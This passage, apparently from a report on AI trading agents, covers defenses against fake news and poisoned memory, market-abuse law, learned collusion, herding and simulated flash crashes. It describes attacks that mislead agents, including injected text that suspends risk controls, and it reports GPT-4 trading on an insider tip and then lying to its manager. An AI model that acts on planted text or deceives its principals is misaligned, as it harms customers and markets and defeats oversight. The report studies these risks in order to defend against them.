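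These results come from one month of a rising market, with a single result for each condition, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The failures are still plausible, because they follow from ordinary trading logic applied to the wrong holdings. Published designs also allow them. Wang and Saxena audited the released code of seven trading systems and found that four, including FinMem and FinAgent, stored memories and reused them without checking their contents.

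### Which defenses work

Checking the source would have done little against the historical hoaxes, which came through a hacked news account, impostors with verification marks and a real press release service. Wang and Saxena think all four would probably have passed a check of the source's label. An agent could instead act only on official company filings, which are harder to fake, but it would then miss most of what the customer pays a news and social media service to find.

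Asking for a second source is better if that source is independent. If a news site rewrites the post about the pump maker and a feed summarizes both, the agent has three items with one origin. In Wang and Saxena's benchmark, invented agreement between several sources changed 62 percent of decisions. They recommend requiring unrelated feeds to agree, but they haven't tested this on a trading model.

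Confirmation takes time, and they warn that the chance to profit from news fades within seconds or minutes. This is a serious objection for a fast trader, but waiting would cost the customer with $10,000 very little, because her agent reads the news once a day and is usually too late to profit from it anyway.

Filters that look for commands can catch some prompt injection, but they miss a false news story because it contains no commands. Wang and Saxena's agent responded to the surface signs of credible reporting. Removing certain signs from one false claim cut its success rate from 100 percent to zero, although the claim stayed the same. A filter that blocked everything with those signs would also block real breaking news.

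A stronger model can spot a falsehood that contradicts something else in its input. Invented price indicators never misled GPT-4o, because it had the real ones, but invented facts still changed its decision in 93 percent of trials. Liu and colleagues likewise found that an agent was harder to mislead when it was given evidence from past prices. But past prices can't show whether the SEC has opened an investigation, and they are useless if the attacker also controls the price feed.

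Using several agents helps only in some arrangements. In Wang and Saxena's test on eight stocks, a false news story changed a single agent's decision in 75 percent of trials. When three analysts debated the news before a trader acted, the rate was still 74 percent because the analysts came to agree on the false story. It fell to 9 percent when the analysts reported separately to an agent that compared their assessments. Na and colleagues showed that such hierarchies can still be attacked. They added text suspending the risk controls to the input of the agent that made the final decision, and got the trade they wanted on 96 to 99 percent of the days when the attack could have changed the trade. The attack requires access to the system, but it shows the danger of giving one agent both the safety checks and the final decision.

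Corrupted records need a separate remedy. Before every decision, software can compare the agent's notes with the broker's record through a connection the agent doesn't control. For news, Wang and Saxena suggest keeping uncertain information in a separate store until something confirms it. The pump maker's supposed investigation would then stay in the notes as one unconfirmed post, and the agent could discard it after the company's denial.

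They also propose limiting how much of the portfolio a single unverified item can change. They expect developers to adopt this limit sooner than most other measures, but they haven't measured how well it works. The limit applies whether or not the agent recognizes that an item is false. If the cap were a tenth of the account, an invented takeover offer could lead the agent to put at most $1,000 of the customer's money into the pump maker.

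## Can an agent break market rules without being told to?

An agent can break market rules even if its owner asked only for a profit and nobody deceived it. In simulations, a language model traded on inside information and then lied about it, and simpler learning programs stopped competing with each other without communicating. Whether such conduct is illegal often depends on intent, which is hard to establish when the owner's only instruction was to make money.

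### What the law prohibits

Insider dealing, which Americans usually call insider trading, means trading on important information that the public doesn't have. Spoofing means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. In wash trading, the same person is on both sides of a trade, so the shares seem to change hands but don't. Collusion is coordination between competitors who would otherwise reduce each other's profits. The table gives simplified versions of the main tests.

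| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Insider dealing | Trading while aware of important nonpublic information, in breach of a duty of trust, with intent to deceive | Having inside information and using it to trade |
| Spoofing | In futures, bidding or offering with intent to cancel before execution; in shares, placing orders to deceive others or induce them to trade | Placing orders that give, or are likely to give, a misleading signal or that produce an artificial price |
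| Wash trading | Trading without a change of ownership, for the purpose of creating a false appearance of activity | Same test as for spoofing |
| Collusion | An agreement that unreasonably restrains trade | An agreement or "concerted practice" whose object or effect is to restrict competition |

The US rules in the table generally depend on intent. For securities fraud, most courts also accept recklessness, and the SEC can bring some claims on negligence alone. For spoofing in futures, the regulator's 2013 guidance requires more than recklessness.

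The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 puts more weight on effect. Its main test for manipulation covers orders that are likely to give a misleading signal, whatever the trader intended, and it expressly includes orders from algorithms. The trader can defend an order by showing a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. For insider dealing, the EU's Court of Justice held in the 2009 Spector case, under an earlier directive, that someone who trades while holding inside information is presumed to have used it unless they show otherwise. Intent matters more in criminal cases, because EU countries are required to criminalize market abuse only when it is serious and intentional.

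Effects on competition also matter under EU competition law, but only once an agreement or concerted practice has been shown. In both the US and the EU, companies may watch their rivals and adapt to them independently. Two programs that learn to compete less aggressively with each other could therefore raise profits as a cartel would and still fall outside the ban on cartels.

### Whose intent?

Prosecutors can look for intent behind an older algorithm in the instructions to its programmer. In 2015 a US jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing with software that placed large orders and rapidly cancelled them. Its programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act as a decoy.

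The customer with $10,000 did not ask her agent to break market rules. She wrote "Trade on news and social media", the developer trained a general-purpose model, and the broker supplied the tools. If the agent discovers that placing and cancelling a large order improves the price it gets, there may be no person who intended to mislead anyone. Even if the conduct is unlawful, it may be unclear whether the customer, the developer or the broker is responsible.

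The agent's own notes may not fill the gap, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it does. A note such as "cancel this before anyone trades against it" would certainly interest a prosecutor, but the agent may not act on what it writes. Tran and Yu (2026) found in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. An agent could also place misleading orders without writing about misleading anyone.

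Whether an accidental self-trade breaks market rules can depend on the legal test. In *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 sometimes traded with their own earlier orders while quoting prices to buy and sell. The US definition of wash trading requires a purpose of faking activity, so accidental self-trades wouldn't meet it, although brokers still have to watch for patterns of self-trades. Under the EU test, a misleading impression of activity could be enough.

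### Trading on a tip

The best-known experiment on insider dealing is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage investments for a fictional firm. Messages told the model that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, and it looked for good ordinary trades but found none. The model, which knew that management disapproved of insider trading, then received a tip about an unannounced merger.

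GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs. In about 90 percent of those runs, it hid the real reason from its manager, and it usually repeated the false explanation when questioned. Forbidding illegal trades in the prompt made the behavior much rarer but did not eliminate it. Lagarde cited research of this kind in her Frankfurt speech, according to The Brussels Times.

The researchers built the scenario to produce misconduct, so we can't infer from the rates how often an agent would do this in ordinary use. The model tested, GPT-4, dates from March 2023, and no rerun with the models in Robinhood's September demonstration appears to be public. The experiment does show that a model can break a rule it has been told about in order to reach a goal, without anyone suggesting it.

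A retail agent could come across inside information in a more ordinary way. Suppose our customer works for a bank that is advising on a takeover of the pump maker, and she has connected her own agent to both her work email and her brokerage account. The agent reads a draft of the offer and buys 100 shares. She didn't expect the trade, so it would be difficult to prove that she intended to deceive anyone. She would have a harder time defending herself under the EU rules, because she had the information and the trade in her account used it. Denying the agent access to her work email would prevent the problem without relying on the model to recognize it.

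### How learning programs come to act like a cartel

The research on collusion between trading programs mostly concerns reinforcement learners, which start with no strategy and learn from the profits of their own trades. Unlike language models, these programs don't read news and can't explain a plan.

To illustrate the possible gain, suppose two traders both know that a share is worth $52, while everyone else expects it to be worth $40. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

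| What they do | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | $48.00 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 each | $46.00 | $18,000 each |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $47.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Each trader earns 12.5 percent more when both hold back than when both compete. But either can earn another $2,250 by competing while the other holds back, so both should end up competing unless something deters them. If the other trader responds by competing for two rounds, the trader who stopped holding back first loses $2,000 in each, which adds up to more than the $2,250 gain.

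In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put two learning programs into a market of this sort. The programs know the asset's true value in each period. Other participants include "noise traders", who place random orders; investors who respond to the price but not to information about value; and a market maker who sets the price after seeing the total orders.

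Each program keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation it can distinguish. A situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. After each trade, the program adjusts the score for that order in that situation, based on the profit just made and the future profit it expects from the next situation. At first it often tries orders at random, and later it almost always picks the order with the highest score.

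When there is little random trading, the last price shows how aggressively the other program traded. If the price stayed close to what cautious trading would produce, both programs learn to remain cautious, because caution now leads to another profitable round. If the price moved much further, they learn to trade aggressively. Each program has only learned which order scores best after a large price move, and does not understand its response as a punishment.

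Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one program to trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more at first, but in the next period both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared. In the low-noise market, the programs' profits were about 10 percent higher than under competition, which was about three-quarters of the possible gain from acting as a cartel.

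With a lot of random trading, the programs still ended up trading cautiously, but for a different reason. When a large order coincides with an unlucky price move, it loses heavily, so the program gives it a low score and stops using it. The program then never corrects that score, even though the order is good on average. When an order gets lucky, the program keeps using it until its score falls to a realistic level. Over time, this eliminates good aggressive orders and leaves cautious ones. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively in this market, the other didn't react.

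Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is largely right about the law, which is also why the finding worries regulators. As an economic argument, it is stronger against the second mechanism, where two programs make the same mistake and happen to profit from it. It is weaker against the first, where each program's reaction makes cheating unprofitable, because the same threat holds a human cartel together.

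### Do language models do the same?

Several studies have reported that language models setting prices for competing sellers keep those prices above the competitive level. High prices alone don't prove that the models are colluding, because a model that misunderstands its market may also charge too much. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of LLM agents reached the competitive price less reliably than markets of people, but collusion is only one possible cause.

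Tran and Yu therefore copied each simulated market partway through a run. In one copy they forced an agent to cheat for one period, for instance by cutting its price by 10 percent, and then compared how its rival behaved in the two copies. The prompts never mentioned competition, collusion or punishment.

As traders, the language models showed little sign of collusion. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level and didn't respond to cheating. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano traded even more cautiously than a cartel would, but it earned slightly less than it would have under competition and didn't punish other traders. A regulator looking only at its orders might have suspected a cartel.

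There was one clear exception, in pricing. Of nine models given only a prompt, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival, by matching the rival's price cuts in full. Two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel, and its prices were on average higher than a monopolist would choose. This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would do the same when trading shares, because a seller can see a rival's price directly, while a trader has to infer a rival's orders from a market price that other traders also move.

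Training on profits can teach language models to behave more like a cartel. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to set prices against different opponents. It learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one when it trained against copies of itself, but learned to match price cuts when its opponent kept undercutting. Two copies of this second version could earn nearly full cartel profits, and in four of nine training runs they made cheating unprofitable. Nobody had rewarded the model for colluding. A firm that trains its agents on trading profits would have more reason to test for this than a customer who types instructions into an ordinary model.

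### Planned bubbles

The programs in the 2025 paper react to the last price, but a program that plans ahead can also trade to influence future prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with a few informed speculators and many investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Other traders would normally correct a mispriced share, but in this market they have limited capacity to do so.

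The speculators first buy aggressively at the same time, and the rising price draws in the investors who follow trends. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back sharply. The speculators can also reverse the strategy, pushing the price too low before buying.

Human speculators would find such a plan hard to keep to, because once the bubble is large, each wants to sell before the others. And if someone fails to join in and no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish him. Dou reports that reinforcement learners with a planning component still discovered the strategy without communicating. They used a more elaborate version of the price-based punishments described above. When trend-following was strong, the learners made the market much more fragile. Goldstein (2026), presenting the work at a European Central Bank forum, described bubbles followed by "crash-like"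 reversals.

If people agreed to do this, it would clearly be market manipulation. US law prohibits raising a price through a series of trades for the purpose of inducing others to buy, but nobody gave these programs that purpose. The EU's effects test fits better because the trades push the price to an artificial level.

A customer's agent is more likely to fall victim to this strategy than to carry it out. An account of $10,000 can't push up a mid-sized company's share price for long, but an agent that buys whatever has been rising is the kind of investor the speculators need. Some of the customer-configured agents that Barton and colleagues studied traded this way.

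### Would it happen in a real market?

The number of competitors is one reason for doubt. Dou and colleagues used two informed traders in their baseline, and their theory predicts that collusion weakens as more join. They also gave every program the same algorithm and settings. They argue that traders would avoid better algorithms because an arms race would wipe out everyone's profits. This is optimistic, because the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up. Trading firms already compete in this way.

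Noise makes retaliation harder but doesn't guarantee competition. In the simulations, programs stopped punishing each other when random trading was heavy, but the learning error then produced high profits. Retaliation also required many investors who ignored information about the asset's value. Tran and Yu's standard trading market doesn't appear to include such investors, which may be why their own reinforcement learners reacted only weakly to cheating even when noise was low, and cheating remained profitable.

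Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. An agent that decides once a day would need about 79,000 years of trading to complete 20 million periods. A firm could instead train it in a simulator, as the researchers did, where a whole experiment took at most six hours on 400 processor cores. But real rivals might behave differently from the simulated ones the agent learned from. Newer methods may need much less training. A later revision of *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites a 2026 study by Frick in which these methods reached high prices far sooner than the older kind of learner.

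Results from one kind of AI also may not apply to another. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learners with language models in a simulation of investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. The reinforcement learners coordinated well, though they withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. The language models held more varied beliefs, which weakened their coordination.

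A more basic problem with applying the cartel scenario to retail agents is that the simulated traders know what the asset is worth and place orders big enough to move its price. Our customer's agent is buying 25 shares and doesn't know what they are worth. A few large funds training similar systems in the same thinly traded market would be much closer to the simulation.

If the agents did collude, it would be hard to detect. As Goldstein points out, investigators find human collusion through communication or shared intent, and here there may be neither. Regulators also can't copy a real exchange and force one trader to cheat, as researchers can with a simulated market. The learning error leaves even less evidence, because its only symptom is that well-informed traders buy and sell a little less than they should.

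Some deliberate misconduct may be easier to prevent, because a model can refuse to take part. Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet 5.5 to design spoofing schedules that would evade the simulator's surveillance rules, and it declined in all 240 rounds. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since they tried only one model and one wording. A refusal also depends on the model recognizing the request as misconduct, and the same model traded with itself by accident, without being asked to. Reinforcement learners offer no such protection. Nandi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Byrd in which one discovered spoofing during training.

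No regulator appears to have brought a public market-abuse case over trades that an LLM agent chose. The SEC's early AI cases were about advertising. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. The absence of cases is weak evidence that agents follow market rules, because retail agents have been available only since spring 2026 and investigations are slow. Coscia, for example, placed his decoy orders in 2011, and the jury convicted him in 2015.

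## What happens when many agents react alike, and what stops it?

Agents can damage a market without breaking any rule or coordinating with each other. If they reason from the same models or information, they may herd, which means buying or selling the same thing at the same time. For example, many agents might read the same news and sell within a few minutes, pushing the price down much further than the news justifies. In a simulation by Wang and Saxena, 400 agents reacting to one fake headline drove the price down almost 10 percent, and simple controls outside the model prevented such a fall. Retail agents probably don't yet hold enough money to do this to a large company's shares, but a thinly traded share would be easier to crash.

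### How similar decisions become a crash

At any moment, only so many buyers are waiting near a share's current price. Suppose buyers have placed limit orders for 1,000 of the pump maker's shares at $38.50, another 1,000 at $38.40, and so on down in ten-cent steps. A customer who sells 25 shares gets $38.50, and the price stays where it was. If 400 customers each sell 25 shares at once, their 10,000 shares use up the buy orders at ten prices, and the last sellers get $37.60.

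The same sales would probably do little harm if they were spread over a whole day, because new buyers would have time to notice the lower price. In a sudden fall, buyers may wait because they can't tell whether the sellers know something they don't. Some of the other agents that follow the share sell to limit their losses, and others sell because they take the fall as confirmation that the bad news was true. Their sales lower the price again, which gives the remaining agents more reason to sell.

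### The 2010 flash crash and the pause that followed

Automated trading produced a spiral of this kind on 6 May 2010. A US fund manager began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, through an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large US companies was about 9 percent below the previous day's close, and nearly a trillion dollars of market value had briefly disappeared. Many buyers withdrew, and a few shares traded for a penny.

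The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover when trading resumed, and most of the sudden fall had reversed within the hour.

US regulators later approved a pause for individual shares, called Limit Up-Limit Down. It prohibits trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For shares that cost more than $3, the limit during most of the day is 5 percent for those in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 indexes and 10 percent for most others. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

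The rule catches sudden falls better than slow ones. Suppose the pump maker's shares have a 5 percent limit and have traded at $40 for five minutes, so nobody can trade below $38. A sudden drop to $37.40 would hit the limit. But if the price slides steadily to $37.40 over four minutes, the five-minute average falls to $38.96 and the limit to about $37, so trading continues even though the shares have lost 6.5 percent.

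### Do language models make the same decisions?

In 2025 the finance researcher Alejandro Lopez-Lira had language models trade with each other in a simulated market. The models traded as value investors, trend followers or market makers, depending on their prompts. He warned that prompts could produce correlated trades that affect market stability. Customers who copy a popular prompt may therefore make similar trades even though their accounts are separate.

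Using different models gives limited protection because they often make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, chance alone would give 33 percent. The mistakes of larger and more accurate models were more alike, even when different companies had built the models.

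They also cite a prediction-market study in which ten language-model forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Under a standard formula, if every pair of n forecasters has errors with the same correlation ρ, their average is as informative as that of this many independent forecasters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasters are worth only 1.4 independent ones when the correlation between them, ρ, is about 0.68. A customer who asks several models for a second opinion may get much less independent advice than she thinks.

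Ross and colleagues found that language-model traders mispriced an asset together after reading the same misleading commentary. More capable models behaved more alike, so better agents could make the market more fragile.

Shared information also makes agents act more alike. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published trading designs, all of which use past prices and 14 of which use news. Retail customers also share feeds, such as Robinhood's social media service. Barton and colleagues saw the effect in practice when almost half of their agents' new positions came from a list of big movers.

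But the similarity has limits. Anand and colleagues found that language models held more varied beliefs about a mutual fund than reinforcement learners did. The three models in the headline tests usually sold on news of an SEC investigation, but they disagreed about whether to sell, hold or buy when the price fell without news.

### Four hundred agents in one market

Wang and Saxena put these measured responses into a simulated market to see how many agents it takes to cause a crash. The market trades one share for an hour, and the share is always really worth $100. Every second, its price changes as follows:

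price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + small random noise

Here λ is the price change per share, which starts at $0.0004. It can rise to five times that when prices have been volatile over the past minute, because buyers tend to withdraw at such times, as they did in 2010. "Value traders" push the price back towards $100 by buying 80 shares per second for every dollar it is below $100, and selling at the same rate for every dollar it is above.

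Each agent starts with 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, roughly the time TradingAgents needed in its fastest configuration. The agents' decisions are staggered across those four minutes. An agent buys or sells with the probability measured for its model, given the recent price change and its own gain or loss. If it sells, it sells all its shares in one order.

Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks begins:

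- A fake headline about an SEC investigation reaches 14 out of 15 agents on average. Without agents, it lowers the price by 0.1 percent.
- A large investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6 percent.
- In an imitation of 2010, an investor sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. The price falls by 9.2 percent and then recovers.

The researchers ran each setting 50 times with different random noise. They reused the same 50 sets of noise across settings, so differences between the settings didn't come from luck.

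The last two falls are easy to check by hand. Under steady selling, the price stops falling once the value traders buy as fast as the others sell:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means 200 per second, so the price should fall by $2.50. Selling 220,000 over five minutes should lower it by about $9.20.

The 400 agents also held 120,000 shares, worth $12 million, but after the fake headline they sold within about four minutes instead of ten. The price fell by an average of about 9.6 percent at its lowest point. The formula predicts a fall of only about $6 on a $100 share, because it assumes even selling. In the simulation, orders arrived in uneven bursts of 300 shares, and each burst made the price more sensitive to the next. When this sensitivity, λ, was held constant, 200 DeepSeek agents never caused a fall of 5 percent, which Wang and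 Saxena call a flash crash. Under the usual rule, which lets λ rise, they did so in more than 90 percent of runs, and 300 agents did so every time.

The price recovered within minutes, but the agents' owners had already sold at the bottom. With 400 agents, they lost 5.2 percent of their holdings compared with keeping the shares. Anyone who had sold the share short before posting the headline would have profited.

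When the shock was a falling price instead of false news, the result depended on which language model the agents used. In the simulation of the 2010 crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. The same number of Gemini agents deepened it to 10.8 percent, and Luna agents had no effect.

Each probability comes from only nine of the model's answers. When the researchers resampled those answers, the 17.3 percent figure mostly stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 percent. But the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the milder selling into a flash crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so nine answers are too few to estimate that share reliably.

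The main result also held when the model could react to the crash as it happened. In 15 further runs, Luna made a new decision for each agent at the current simulated price. The market crashed in 14 of these runs, the same number as with the stored probabilities.

### What stopped the crashes

The exchange pause didn't help against the headline. In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, the simulated version of Limit Up-Limit Down was never triggered, because the sales arrived over four minutes and the five-minute average fell along with the price. Real exchanges update that average only when it has moved by at least 1 percent, so their limits lag further behind the price. Wang and Saxena don't mention this delay when they describe their version, and the real pause might be triggered by some of the falls that theirs missed.

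They then tested three controls that work without asking the model:

- **A freeze** blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually large fall within 60 seconds. "Unusually large" means more than three times the standard deviation of one-minute price changes in a calm market.
- **Hard limits** cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3 percent of the value of a full position. They use the broker's prices instead of anything the model has read.
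- **A second-source rule** lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

The table shows the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| | Fake headline | Milder selling | Imitation of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Freeze only | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
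| Hard limits only | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Second-source rule only | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| All three controls | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The second-source rule works perfectly against the headline because the simulation provides no second source. A real hoax may get copied, and agents could then mistake a copy for a second source. When the rule failed for half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88 percent of runs. The rule also can't help when agents sell because of the price itself.

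The hard limits have the opposite weakness. An agent can sell on a headline before it has lost anything, so a few runs with a headline shock still ended in a crash. The freeze works against all three shocks because it responds to the price, whatever caused the selling.

The freeze works partly because its trigger is very sensitive. The simulation has little random noise, so the threshold of three standard deviations is only about 20 cents on a $100 share, and a single sale of 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents. The freeze therefore starts after the first few sales, before most agents have acted. It also causes false alarms. In a calm hour, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut these averages to 0.2 and 1.5, and the controls still worked nearly as well.

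A freeze could trap a customer in a share whose true value has fallen. Wang and Saxena tested this concern by cutting a share's true value by 8 percent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, and their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held on. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

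This benefits the owners as a group. But an individual customer could do better by selling early while everyone else is frozen, so she has little reason to turn on such a control voluntarily.

### Why automatic selling and faster agents made it worse

Many investors use a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically when the price falls to a chosen level. The customer's plan to sell shares in the pump maker at $36 is an example. This is a sensible way for one small investor to limit losses, though the shares may sell for less than the chosen price if the market falls suddenly.

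In the simulation, one rule stopped agents from trading once they had lost 3 percent. When a rule that sold their shares at the same loss replaced it, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first automatic sales pushed the price below other agents' thresholds, which triggered more sales. In the imitation of 2010, the freeze didn't help because stop-loss orders bypassed it, and the price collapsed in all 150 runs.

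The price rule explains why the damage was so large. If all 400 agents sell in the same second, their 120,000 shares, at $0.0004 per share, lower the price by $48, even before λ rises. The exact size of the collapse means little, because a real price wouldn't fall in strict proportion to the shares sold, and a fall this sudden would trigger the exchange pause. But the chain reaction is real, and the futures exchange's five-second pause in 2010 came from a system designed to interrupt cascades of stop orders.

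Faster models don't solve the problem either. In the imitation of 2010, the fall deepened to 35.9 percent when DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240. They noticed the fall sooner and sold while the large investor was still selling. They also made their sales in a quarter of the time. At that pace, 400 agents can sell 2,000 shares per second, and the formula above gives a fall of $25 from their sales alone. The freeze and hard limits kept the fall at about 9 percent even with the faster agents.

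### What central bankers have said

Central bankers have worried about this for several years. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed "deep trading agents" based on neural networks. He said they could create an "increasingly brittle and highly correlated financial market", according to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*, and wanted firms to test them alongside other agents in a simulation before using them. Reuters (2024) also reported a concern that neural networks might learn to profit by deliberately making a shock worse. This goes beyond the herding in Wang and Saxena's market, where the agents never try to cause a crash.

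Hall was describing a possible future. Many trading firms still seemed to be using simpler machine learning, the law firm Ashurst noted in its summary of the speech. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, but that herding could become one, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve also warned in February 2025 that widespread use of generative AI in trading could lead to herding and amplify volatility. Later that year, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, listed the use of similar models among the ways AI could increase systemic risk. They suggested stronger trading pauses as one possible response.

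Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June 2026, that AI "could amplify volatility" when markets are under stress, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. But her most immediate concern was cyberattacks, Central Banking reported in *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks*.

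In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI agents that trade for retail investors at brokerages, including whether the agents might herd.

### Could retail agents crash a share today?

The money involved is still small. The 400 simulated agents held $12 million, which is about 5 percent of the $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts. Those accounts average roughly $1,700, so it would take about 7,000 of them, with all their money in the same share, to match the simulated agents' $12 million. If each account put a tenth of its money into that share, it would take about 70,000, or nearly half of all the agentic accounts Robinhood had reported by September.

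Wang and Saxena's comparison by number of accounts greatly overstates how close retail agents are to causing a crash. They found that 1,500 simulated agents were enough to crash a market five times as deep, and pointed out that this is about 1 percent of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one stock, so together they hold $45 million, which equals 18 percent of the money in all those accounts.

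Smaller companies are more exposed. The simulated market resembles that of a thinly traded share, and fewer agents would be needed to produce the same effect in a share with even fewer buyers. A popular social media story could also lead many agents to buy shares in one such company before a false report appears.

Real agents are also more varied than the simulated ones. Wang and Saxena tested several kinds of variety. The table shows how often the fake headline then caused a flash crash with DeepSeek's responses, or with a mixture of the three models.

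| | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic setup | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor in the prompts | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent decides every 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Variety among agents mostly raises the number needed to cause a crash. Even when decision times ranged from one to ten minutes, 600 agents caused a crash in 97 percent of runs. Mixing the three models hardly helped when agents were reacting to the headline, because all three models usually sold on it. Mixing did help when the price fell for another reason, because only some of the agents then sold.

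Giving agents different prompts can also make a price fall worse. Luna did not respond to falling prices under the standard prompt, but it sold when told that it was trading for a trend-following investor. A group of 400 Luna agents with a mix of the five investor types deepened the fall in the simulated 2010 crash from 9.2 to 12.7 percent.

Agents that buy after a fall could slow a crash, as human bargain hunters do. In the simulation, however, Gemini's purchases didn't offset its own sales, because it also sold some positions that were losing money. Every simulated agent already owns the share, so no agents with spare cash are looking for something cheap to buy. The market also has only one share, a true value that everyone else seems to know, and no professional firms competing to trade against the agents. These simplifications make the number of agents needed for a real crash very uncertain.

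In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how varied they are, how closely their trades are linked and how many rely on the same infrastructure. His framework is theoretical, but the simulation results fit it. He expects most financial agents to work under human supervision in the near term, which would probably spread their orders out over time. Robinhood's in-app agents, for instance, ask for approval by default, and 400 customers are unlikely to all approve their trades within the same four minutes.

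Relying on a person to check every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic", Breeden said, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Robinhood's customers can already switch approval off. Their agents will then sell as soon as the agents decide to, like those in the simulation.

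## What do regulators already require of automated trading systems?

US, EU and UK rules already require automatic checks between a trading program and the market. These checks must reject orders that are far too large or badly priced, and they can do so regardless of whether a person, an ordinary algorithm or a language model chose the trade. Rules that require firms to test their programs are harder to apply to an LLM agent, because its behavior can change overnight even if nobody edits the code. The testing rules also apply to brokers and trading firms, and mostly don't cover customers who write their own instructions. Rules in India and China do cover customers' own programs.

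### The US market access rule

Some US brokers used to let customers send unchecked orders to an exchange under the broker's identity, a practice known as naked access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which banned it, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

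The ban is part of Rule 15c3-5, which was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 17*, an online edition of US federal regulations. It applies to brokers with market access, meaning they can send orders to an exchange or a similar trading venue. It covers orders generated by computers as well as those typed by people, so it still applies to a broker when a customer's agent chose the trade.

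Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker's first duty is to set a credit limit for each customer in advance and reject any order that would exceed it. The broker must also set a similar limit, called a capital threshold, for its own trading. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff leave the amounts to the broker's judgment but expect it to examine the customer's finances and trading patterns and to be able to justify its choice.

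This limit protects the broker more than the customer. If our customer has $10,000 in cash and her agent spends it all on the pump maker's shares, she could lose the whole amount without costing the broker anything, because the broker has lent her nothing. The rule therefore gives the broker no reason to reject the order.

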